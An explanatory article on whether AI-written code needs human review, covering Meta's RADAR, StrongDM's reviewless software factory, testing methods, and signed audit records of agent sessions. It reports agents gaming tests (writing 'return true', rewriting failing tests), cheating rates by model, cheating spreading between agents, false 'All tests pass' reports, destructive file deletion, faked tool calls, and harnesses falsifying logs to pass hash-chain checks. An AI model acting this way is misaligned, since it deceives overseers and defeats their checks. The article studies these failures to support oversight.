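Using the score to skip review is also a problem because the model learned from changes made when Meta's normal process included human review, so it estimates how risky a change is *after* a person has checked it. Suppose engineers often make a certain mistake in address forms, and reviewers nearly always catch it. Such changes rarely cause incidents, so the model learns to score them as safe. If the company then stops reviewing them, their risk scores will still be low, and the mistakes will reach customers unless RADAR's reviewer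 model catches them. This mattered less during a code freeze, when a low score let a change land sooner but did not replace human review.

### What a randomized comparison would add

Meta could settle much of this by randomly assigning half of the changes that pass every gate to human review before they land. The two groups would have a similar mix of easy and difficult changes, even in ways that no model measures. If the group without human review had more incidents, the difference would show roughly how many a reviewer prevents. Equal rates would give Meta a much stronger case for RADAR than it has now.

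Such a trial would have to be very large because incidents among these changes are rare. At one fiftieth of the 2023 rate, 100,000 changes would cause about three incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate, Meta would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group. At RADAR's peak volume, with about 60% of changes passing, the trial would take around three months. People would have to review about 7,500 changes a day, which is the work RADAR is supposed to save.

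Meta could make the trial smaller by measuring reverts, which are probably more common. Or it could have engineers review a random sample of changes that RADAR has already approved and count the faults they find. This would directly measure what human reviewers would have caught.

Meta already runs randomized trials of code review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a five-week trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half got the usual review. For the other half, the software assigned an additional reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to land the change without resolving the risk warning. In that second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, and changes took only 0.45% longer to land. But the trial did not measure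 incidents, and a lower score from a risk model is only indirect evidence of safer code. The trial also covered only the riskiest changes, so its results are weak evidence about the low-risk ones that RADAR handles.

The web-hosting company Vercel offers a closer comparison. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels changes to the company's main web code as high or low risk. Low-risk changes no longer need a reviewer, but engineers can still ask for one. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

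This comparison is fairer than Meta's because both groups were low-risk. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have asked for help with the ones they were unsure about. The sample is also small. Zero reverts in 671 changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is higher than the reviewed group's 0.39%. Vercel can reasonably say it found no harm, but the data doesn't fully support its claim that mandatory review "was already theater". The fact that 52% of its reviews had produced no comments is better evidence for that claim, but it isn't conclusive, because a reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change and engineers may take more care when they expect a review.

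Vercel found that reviewers with fewer low-risk changes to read reached large, high-risk ones after an average of 9 hours instead of 24.7. Meta has not measured this effect. If it also occurs at Meta, RADAR could prevent incidents caused by changes it doesn't approve itself, and a trial limited to low-risk changes would not detect that benefit.

Anthropic faces the same measurement problem. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team tries to minimize human review time without raising reverts or incidents. To do this, it has to know whether a rise in either came from less review or from differences in the code changes themselves.

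### A time cannot fall by "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". That figure can't be literally correct, because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero.

DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the 330% figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction in time of about 70%. The figure could also mean that changes with human review took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which is a reduction of about 77%. If a change with human review took 10 hours, one with RADAR would take about 3 hours under the first interpretation and 2.3 under the second.

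The paper also reports that code changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. If the total time fell by 70% or more, something besides review probably got faster too. RADAR's changes may have been simpler, so their authors had less to revise. If so, part of the time saved also comes from sorting simpler changes into RADAR. The paper describes its method as a comparison of trends between groups but does not give the full statistical model, so outsiders can't separate the effect of this sorting from the effect of RADAR itself.

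### Knowledge and trust in the author

Reviewers also learn how the code works, and junior engineers learn from their seniors' comments. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments were about defects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automated review could reduce this learning. They say the trade-off is currently favorable because RADAR's changes are "qualitatively different" from those that people typically review, and that this may no longer hold as RADAR expands. They are probably right that little is lost when no person reviews the removal of an unused function. But if the two kinds of change differ that much, we can't learn much about what review contributes by comparing their incident rates.

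PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, began at Meta and has adopted GreenLight, a narrower version of the system. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that GreenLight was in use. When PyTorch (2026) announced its plans in May, it said the system would approve changes only from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files, because RADAR depends on trust in the author. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, including someone who has designed the change to fool a reviewer model. Vercel similarly withholds automatic approval from first-time contributors, however harmless their changes look.

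## Testing code that no person reads: StrongDM's software factory

Meta's RADAR lets a code change skip human review only when it looks unlikely to cause trouble. A team at StrongDM, which sells software for managing employees' access to company computer systems, skips human review for all its code. In February 2026 the team made public its rules that people neither write nor review the code.

StrongDM's chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), calls this arrangement a *software factory* in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People describe what the software should do, and agents write it, test it and revise it until it passes. The programmer Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, found it remarkable that StrongDM builds security software this way, because that is the last thing most people would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

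### What replaced the reviewers

The team started in July 2025 with three engineers. According to McCarthy, they made little progress until they added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which makes a function report success whatever happens. This passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite a failing test to match its code.

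The engineers responded by moving the important checks out of the agents' reach. They write *scenarios*, stories about what a user does and what should happen, and often store them outside the shared code. For an online shop, a scenario might describe a customer who paid $100, got $60 back for a damaged jacket, and a week later asks for another $60 because the parcel was late. An agent that hasn't seen this scenario can't write code that handles only this case.

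StrongDM's software also has to work with other companies' services, so the team built working copies of six, including Slack and Okta, which manages employee logins. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, says coding agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, the engineer responsible for the copies, also required them to work with the code libraries that customers' programs normally use to connect to the real services. Simulated employees can run through thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies without usage fees. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team can test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

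But an inaccurate copy can hide a danger. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions made in its dashboard but not those made through its API. If an agent had built a copy of Railway that delayed both, the shop's software would have passed every test and then destroyed real data. A team needs to compare its copies with the real services regularly, because the services also change.

The third substitute is a score, which McCarthy calls satisfaction:

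satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, so the same request can have several acceptable results. A language model therefore often has to judge whether a run succeeded.

An average like this can hide the failures that matter most. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99%, whether the other ten showed a date in the wrong format or paid a customer twice. A business could let certain scenarios block a release after a single failure, but McCarthy doesn't say whether StrongDM does. User satisfaction is also an awkward goal for access control, since an employee who gets too much access may be satisfied, so some scenarios have to take the point of view of the security team or an attacker.

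Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the same kind of model writes the code and decides whether it works, so it may miss the same fault in both roles, however many scenarios it runs. People who test each other's code make different assumptions and mistakes, and the paper argues that a software factory loses much of the benefit of those differences.

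The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. The $1,000 would buy ten hours of an experienced reviewer's time each day at $100 an hour, although the AI spending covers writing the code as well as checking it.

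### The record so far

McCarthy's account gives no figures for satisfaction, defects or outages, so readers can't tell how well the factory works. Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the team formed. They are good evidence that three people can build a lot this way, but they can't show how the software holds up after a year of use. The team has released some of its software, including a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations, so outsiders can inspect that code.

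Delinea (2026), a security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, a month after McCarthy's post. Delinea presented the deal as a way to control what AI agents can access, so the sale is not evidence for or against the factory. Two weeks later Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for software factories and other uses of agents. The product relies partly on StrongDM's technology to prove that a verified person authorized what an agent did, which a person can do without reading any of the agent's code.

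Another small factory has published more useful numbers. In Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026), an engineer reports that the pair merged 31 code changes in April and 931 in November. They pay more for automated testing than for AI. Urgent repairs to production fell from eight in August, seven of them for defects, to four in November, one of them for a defect. The repair counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed and those that could wait for an ordinary change. It is unclear how much of the code the engineers read.

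### A refund function that passes its test

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a function that pays refunds but never returns more than the customer paid. The agent writes one that compares each requested refund with the original payment. It also writes a test that checks whether the function approves a $60 refund on a $100 payment and refuses a $120 refund. The function passes. Then a customer who paid $100 asks for a $60 refund twice. Each request is below $100, so the function approves both, and the shop refunds $120.

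The agent misunderstood the task when it wrote the code and then based the test on the same misunderstanding, so it was not cheating. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to cheat, but it doesn't correct this kind of error unless the hidden tests come from someone who understood the task differently.

For that reason, it matters who writes the scenarios. StrongDM says people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. McCarthy's post shows a tool for selecting "synthetic" scenarios, so a model may draft many of them. If it does, people need to add cases the model would miss, such as a customer who asks twice.

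Hidden scenarios can also become less useful as tests the more they are used. If the factory shows an agent which scenarios failed and lets it try again, the agent gradually learns what they contain. After fifty rounds, a high score may mean only that the code fits those scenarios. A team can keep a second set that it runs only once, before release, and replace any scenario whose details have leaked.

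A more thorough way to test the refund function is to state a rule that must hold in every case. If P is the payment and r₁ to rₙ are the refunds the function approves, the rule is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P

In *property-based testing*, a program generates many random inputs and looks for one that breaks a rule like this, so nobody has to think of the failing case in advance. Suppose the program tries pairs of refunds on a $100 payment, picking each amount at random between $0 and $100. About half of the pairs, such as two refunds of $60, will total more than $100, so the chance that it misses the bug ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

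The rule alone is not enough, because a function that rejects every refund also satisfies it. The shop needs a second rule requiring the function to approve any refund within the remaining balance.

| Check | Function that compares each refund with the payment | Function that refuses everything | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves $60 and refuses $120 on a $100 payment | Pass | Fail | Pass |
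| Total refunds never exceed the payment | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Approves any refund within the remaining balance | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Even the function in the last column may fail if two requests arrive at the same time, because both may read the balance before either changes it. The testing program has to send simultaneous requests to find that fault.

*Mutation testing* checks whether a team's tests catch faults. A program inserts a small fault, called a mutant, into the code and reruns the tests. At least one test should fail. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the team has found something its tests don't check.

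Suppose the agent's refund function also adds each refund to a running total for the shop's accounts. The mutation program deletes the line that does this, and the agent's test still passes because it makes only one refund. The surviving mutant shows that no test depends on what the customer has already received. An engineer or another agent investigating this would write a test with two refunds, which would expose the bug.

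Mutation testing works only on code that exists. If the agent had never written a running total, the program would have had no line to delete and might not have revealed the gap. The general rule would still have caught the bug.

### When the tests pass and the maintainers say no

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measured how much ordinary tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems from open-source projects and automated tests grade the results. Four maintainers from three of these projects, who decide which code to accept, reviewed 296 AI-generated changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

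The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68%. METR therefore scored the models against that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes merged would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-generated changes that passed the tests.

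They faulted some changes for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and good hidden scenarios might catch these failures. They faulted others for being wordy or ignoring the project's standards, but StrongDM could dismiss those objections because no person will read its code. METR gave the agents no chance to revise their work after criticism. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do considerably better.

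Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that the tests in these benchmarks can be too strict because programmers wrote them for one particular solution. METR looked for this and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only 1 of 27 problems.

*Hidden checks.* In a more recent experiment, *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave two Claude models ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines and checked their work with tests the agents could not see. Two of the tasks required the agents to write tests, which Schmalbach checked by inserting a fault, such as removing the code that verifies a login token's signature. All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, and no agent changed a file outside its task.

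The experiment gave some agents an ordinary request and others a *delegation contract* that stated the goal, the files they could change and the evidence they had to return. The contract could not improve the results, which were already perfect, but it made them easier to check. Reviewers rated the evidence at 4.7 out of 5 with the contract and 3.9 without it. The share of reports that listed known limitations rose from 0% to 80%, but runs took 38% longer.

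One agent with an ordinary request reported that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. The fix was correct, and two of the three reviewers noticed the false claim. The reviewers were also Claude models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the contracts as helpful. The tasks were too easy to show how agents behave when they can't find an honest solution.

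*AI-written tests.* In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, Leith (2026) asked whether agents write worse tests than people. The AI-written tests came from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, usually deciding for itself when to add a test. Leith compared them with tests from Django and Pandas, two long-established projects where people wrote most of the tests.

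| | Extractor (AI) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when Leith undid the matching code change | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Inserted faults that a test caught in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Inserted faults that a test caught in all the relevant code it ran | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The differences are small, and AI-written tests from two other projects did about as well. Each figure describes single tests, and other tests may catch what one misses, so a rate of about 50% does not mean that half of all bugs get through. Leith also warns that nobody has established how these rates relate to real bugs. One of Extractor's flawed tests was supposed to show that an exact match takes priority over a partial one. Its data contained only one item, so the test still passed after the exact-match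 code was removed.

These results support using AI-written tests to catch later changes that break working code. StrongDM also needs its checks to detect code that was wrong from the start, such as the refund function. The results are less relevant to that problem because the measurements in the first three rows all treat the existing code as correct. If Leith undid the change that added the faulty function, the agent's test would have nothing to run, so it would fail and be counted as effective.

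### Security flaws

None of these studies measured how often AI-written code contains security flaws. Passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure, because most tests check whether software does what a user wants, not whether it refuses what an attacker might try.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer to StrongDM's situation. It examines five files, at least one of them AI-written, from AI agent projects. The files deal mostly with permissions. In one, the code treated a permission meant for a single session as permanent. A tool that checks only whether code is well formed would not catch this error, and the projects' automated checks had not flagged it.

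Kwon also compared AI reviewers with a human tester, who had found eight problems in the files. In the first trial, a Claude model following a detailed review procedure found two of the eight in full and three more in part. With a simple request, the model found none in full. Both reviewers missed three problems in a document, such as text that broke off in the middle. When Kwon repeated the trial with separate sessions and blind scoring, the procedure's advantage disappeared. Reviewers found 6 of a possible 24 problems with the procedure and 5 with the simple request.

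The sample is tiny, and the tester was not an expert programmer or security specialist. The AI reviewers also reported dozens of problems that the tester did not list, so we can't conclude that people review security better than models. But the tester and the AI reviewers found different problems, which supports the Stanford article's concern about a factory in which models do all the checking.

### How often agents cheat

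The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company put 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the rates for several models that do not appear on the tracker's front page.

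| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates probably don't apply directly to the two-person factory, because test scenarios are likely to offer more chances to cheat than ordinary programming does. If they did apply, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated on about 7 of the factory's 931 changes in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 on about 38. Gray Swan also counts other behavior besides faking test results as cheating. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was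 still using.

Agents' instructions matter as well as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. A business that gives agents the same message, for instance by merging any code that passes the tests, may encourage them to cheat.

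Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In a factory where many agents work on the same code, the team should probably remove rejected cheats from everything the other agents can read.

Unverified reports from users suggest that AI agents also cheat on tests in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and its classifier labels 45 of them as test tampering. This small share may be an undercount, because people complain only about what they notice, and someone who never reads the code is unlikely to notice a rewritten test.

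Agents may also search for the answers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA. NIST, the US standards agency, has also found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they were not supposed to have. Hidden scenarios therefore stay hidden only if the team keeps them somewhere the coding agent has no credentials to access, rather than just in a different folder.

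A team can measure how often its agents cheat by planting loopholes in their tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with programming tasks, and software detects when an agent uses a loophole. No person or other model has to recognize the cheating in a long transcript. However, the method detects only the use of planted loopholes, and an agent may find other ways to cheat.

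### Whether anyone should still read the code

Human reviewers can object to working code because it duplicates something the company already has or will make next month's feature much harder to build. A test can't easily check for these problems because their effects come later. METR's maintainers rejected some changes for such reasons. According to the Stanford article, people who stop reading code will also eventually lose the skill to understand or repair a serious failure.

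Supporters of software factories can reply that agents will maintain the code too, so it no longer has to suit a human reader. METR expects maintainers' standards to change as agents write more. The supporters may be right, but a design that confuses people can also confuse agents. Maintenance problems also often take years to appear, and StrongDM's project was only seven months old when McCarthy described it.

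The Stanford article raises the question of who is liable if access-control software fails because of an error no person ever saw: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that trained the model, or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how the software was tested may hear that its satisfaction score was above the threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Software contracts still contain the same disclaimers as when people reviewed the code. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but says that none has done so.

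A company can take responsibility for code without reading it by naming someone who decides which scenarios are sufficient, can stop a release and answers for the result. In *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, Osmani (2026) similarly wants a software factory to have an owner. To do the job properly, this person would need more than a score, such as the power to have someone read the code when a result looks wrong.

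The main argument against reviewing everything is that there is too much code. This problem led Meta to build RADAR, and *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) also describes it. Reading the two-person factory's 931 changes from November at 15 minutes each would take 233 hours, which is more than one person works in a month. Human review is also inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the changes that their projects had once accepted.

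Open-source projects have nevertheless moved toward more review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent its task, so some of this review is not independent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

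The volume of code gives most businesses a reason to choose carefully what people read. The shop's finance manager can check a one-line rule such as "total refunds never exceed the payment" without knowing how to program. People can read all such rules, many of the scenarios, the code that handles money or access, and a random sample of the rest. StrongDM has shown that a small team can build software without reading any of the code. But until it publishes failure rates, a company selling security products has little reason to copy its rule against people reviewing code.

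## What an audit record of an agent's work must contain

A company that releases code nobody has read will sometimes need to find out, months later, how a faulty line got into it. The version history shows what changed, but not which model and tools produced the line, what instructions the agent had, or who approved its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

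In October 2026 Kainan and Hershman proposed a format for the missing information, which they call *agentic process evidence*. Laws that require logging do not define such a format. Their employer, JFrog, sells software-delivery tools and would benefit if companies adopted the idea. Their paper describes a design but does not report anyone using it, and its examples do not come from a real company.

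### A rate limit for the orders service

In the main example, a company wants its orders service to have a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time. A developer, Ada, gives the task to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor. Three agent sessions contribute to the code, and commit bf02510 follows about twenty minutes after the first session starts.

Software attached to the harness saves a log of each session. The first log begins with Ada's prompt, followed by the agent's written reasoning, its request to read the development guidelines, a call that lists the service's web addresses, the creation of a file named `rate_limit.py`, and the agent's final reply. Every entry has a time and an identifier.

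The software then computes a *digest* of each log, a short fingerprint derived from the file's contents. Anyone can recompute it later, and if a single character of the log has changed, the two digests will not match. Finally, the software creates and signs a statement that ties the logs to the commit. The statement follows in-toto, an open format for *attestations*, which are signed claims about how someone produced a piece of software.

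| Part of the record | In the example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | Three logs of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and replies | What Ada asked for and what the agent did |
| Digests | One for each log | Whether anyone has changed a log since |
| Outcome | Commit bf02510 | Which code came from these sessions |
| Model, harness and tools | Claude Opus 4.8, Cursor 3.5.33, three tools | Whether a product that later proves unsafe took part |
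| Instructions | The task's ticket and two sets of company guidelines | Which rules the agent had |
| Owner | Ada | Who answers for the change |
| Reviewer | Ada | Who checked it |
| Signature | From the software that collected the logs | Who vouches for the record |

The format makes much of this optional. A valid statement must name the harness and the owner, but it can leave out the model, the tools and the guidelines, and it must name a reviewer only when a developer worked alongside the agent. The version history lacks these optional details, so a company that wants them recorded would have to make the fields compulsory itself.

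Ada is both the owner and the reviewer, so separation of duties is missing even though every field is filled in. JFrog's *Every Release Needs a Chain of Custody* states that most compliance frameworks prohibit self-approval, and JFrog's release product checks for it. A company could add a rule that rejects any statement with the same name in both fields. The TODO Group (2026) describes an open project, OpenFab, that goes further by requiring a set number of human approvals and preventing people from merging their own changes.

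### What the release gate checks

Before bf02510 goes to production, a program called a *release gate*, which can stop the release, fetches the commit's statement. It checks that an authorized signer produced the statement and that the statement names the commit the company is about to release. It also downloads the three logs and compares each with its digest. Then it applies the company's rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list and that the statement must name a reviewer. Ordinary software can do all of this by comparing fields.

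If the statement is missing or any check fails, the gate blocks the release. In another of the paper's examples, the agent does the same task without Ada's supervision, and the statement lists no reviewer. A company that requires one would block the change until someone had reviewed it. GitHub lets a change through when a required check reports "skipped", so the gate has to report a failure whenever it finds no evidence.

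Some rules take judgment to check, such as a requirement that code follow the company's architecture guidelines. Kainan and Hershman suggest having a language model read the logs and sign a second statement with its verdict. That model could make the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewer models in coding agents, and signing the verdict would not make it more accurate.

The gate also needs a rule for which changes require a statement. If the company exempts code written by people, an agent's commit under a developer's name can pass without any evidence. If every change requires a statement, every programmer needs a way to produce one for work done by hand.

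This gate would not have applied to two of the failures in earlier sections. The paper defines the relevant sessions as those that edited the committed code, so the session in which an AI tool gave the Amazon engineer bad advice would not count if the engineer typed the change by hand. The PocketOS agent committed no code, so there was no release to block, although a session log would have made the deletion much easier to investigate.

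### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Because the statement includes digests of the logs, the signature also exposes later changes to them. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it does not prove the record is complete or true. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record.

The paper's own example shows how little the gate checks whether a log is true. After the agent creates `rate_limit.py`, the log gives the new file's digest as the standard digest of an empty file, presumably as a placeholder. The gate compares the digests of logs, not of the files they mention, so it would accept a signed record in which the agent claims to have added a rate limit but has written nothing.

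Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem by making a harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The harness protected its record with a *hash chain*, in which each digest depends on the one before:

digestₙ = hash(digestₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Editing entry 5 later breaks the chain from that point on. But the chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness falsified the entries before computing the digests.

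Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps appeared in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, but the records still looked orderly.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, one AI examiner recognized 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognized 85% of the altered copies but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, recognized 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

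### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the record of a command that caused damage, and so can an attacker who has taken control of the agent through prompt injection. Kainan and Hershman therefore want to make the log store and the signing key inaccessible to every tool the agent can call.

The paper cites an independent review of the July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged unauthorized messages through a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's storage product. The paper's examples also keep their session logs in Artifactory. Coding agents may need such a store to download software, so a company that also uses it for logs has to protect the logs with credentials that no agent holds.

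Protecting the log does not help if the harness never wrote the entry. To catch missing entries, a company needs a second record from a separate program. Dai and colleagues built a program that recorded all messages between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. They then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records, the program's or the harness's own. With rules they had fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

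Recording the messages alone would not have been enough. In one test, the harness changed a failed test result into a pass before the model or the log received it, so the messages contained the false result. The second record exposed this in all 11 cases because it also contained the test program's *exit code*, a number that indicates success or failure.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran on five harnesses, and a model that knew the rules got past the first version by repeating genuine sentences from the record. Still, a second record did far better than any reader. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model from another company also found none.

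Accountants have long checked a company's books against its bank statement, and an agent's log can be checked against a separate record in the same way. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm can't tell which happened until its mail server also records the program that sent each message.

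For another email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's click to confirm, but the firm's authorization server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's records are complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would need an approval for every email and a mail server that no email can bypass. Zhao adds that an approval should name the exact action it covers. Even an approval that does so would not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

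### Records that companies already keep

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes the *telemetry* (stream of events) that the harness of its coding agent, Codex, sends to a central system. The events include users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and network connections that the harness allowed or blocked. When security software reports unusual behavior by Codex on an employee's computer, an AI agent analyzes these events for OpenAI's security staff, who then decide whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

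This telemetry covers actions that never lead to a code change, such as an unexpected network request, so it would have been more useful at PocketOS than evidence attached to commits. In its account, OpenAI mentions neither signatures nor links from the events to commits. Without such links, an investigator who starts from a faulty line of code would have to find the right session by comparing names and times. Anthropic's Cowork agent makes part of this easier by giving all events that follow from one prompt the same identifier.

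GitHub had already begun to link its agent's sessions to commits when Kainan and Hershman published their argument that existing tools lack this link. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that each commit by its cloud agent would contain a permanent link to the session logs and name the person who had assigned the task. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent also signs each commit. A small tool called Patchwork can also write an in-toto statement for each agent's commit, although version 0.6.9 leaves this off by default.

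GitHub's link is a web address, so it would still work if somebody changed the log. The proposal avoids this weakness by using a digest. The link also covers only GitHub's own agent, while many companies use several. JFrog's product already signs and stores the commits, tickets and approvals behind a release, and the company promised to add agent sessions by the end of 2026.

### Why an agent's explanation is not a record of the cause

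When a language model explains a decision afterwards, as in the PocketOS "confession", it writes new text. It can draw on any of the conversation still in its context, but it has no stored record of the computation that led to the decision.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that a model's explanations of its own behavior can be plausible without matching the process that produced that behavior. It suggests that models may instead reproduce how people in the training data explain their reasoning. Targeted training can fix some of these failures, but an investigator cannot easily tell whether it has fixed the one in question.

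A model's fluent admission of a mistake isn't a sign that it understands the mistake, either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other, yet its guesses were also the most strongly influenced by stereotypes.

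Agents' descriptions of *what* they did are easier to check, because an investigator can compare them with the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for thousands of real coding sessions. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, which is unsurprising for short reports. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but never run them.

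The proposed statement also contains claims of this sort. It has a field for the result, which in Ada's case is "COMPLETED", but no separate field for test results. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions from one developer at Intel, in which agents had edited code and then marked 322 tasks as complete. For 58% of those tasks, it found no test or other check between the edit and the claim. A gate should therefore check the logs for a test run that took place after the last edit.

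Kainan and Hershman also want to log the agent's reasoning during the session. This is better evidence than a later confession because the agent wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. However, it is still text from the model and may not match the actual cause of the agent's behavior. Some harnesses also save only summaries of the reasoning. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning entries, with a median length of 40 characters.

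An investigator can treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for example by rerunning the task with one instruction changed. A summary of events is better built from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that a method for building reports from the logged steps produced much more faithful ones than simply asking a model to write them.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

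A complete log contains whatever the agent read, which may include passwords, customers' addresses and unreleased code. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. Most of the rest were messages and tool calls in which the agents had repeated such text. An agent with access to old session logs could therefore find many credentials like the token at PocketOS, which is another reason to keep logs where agents cannot read them.

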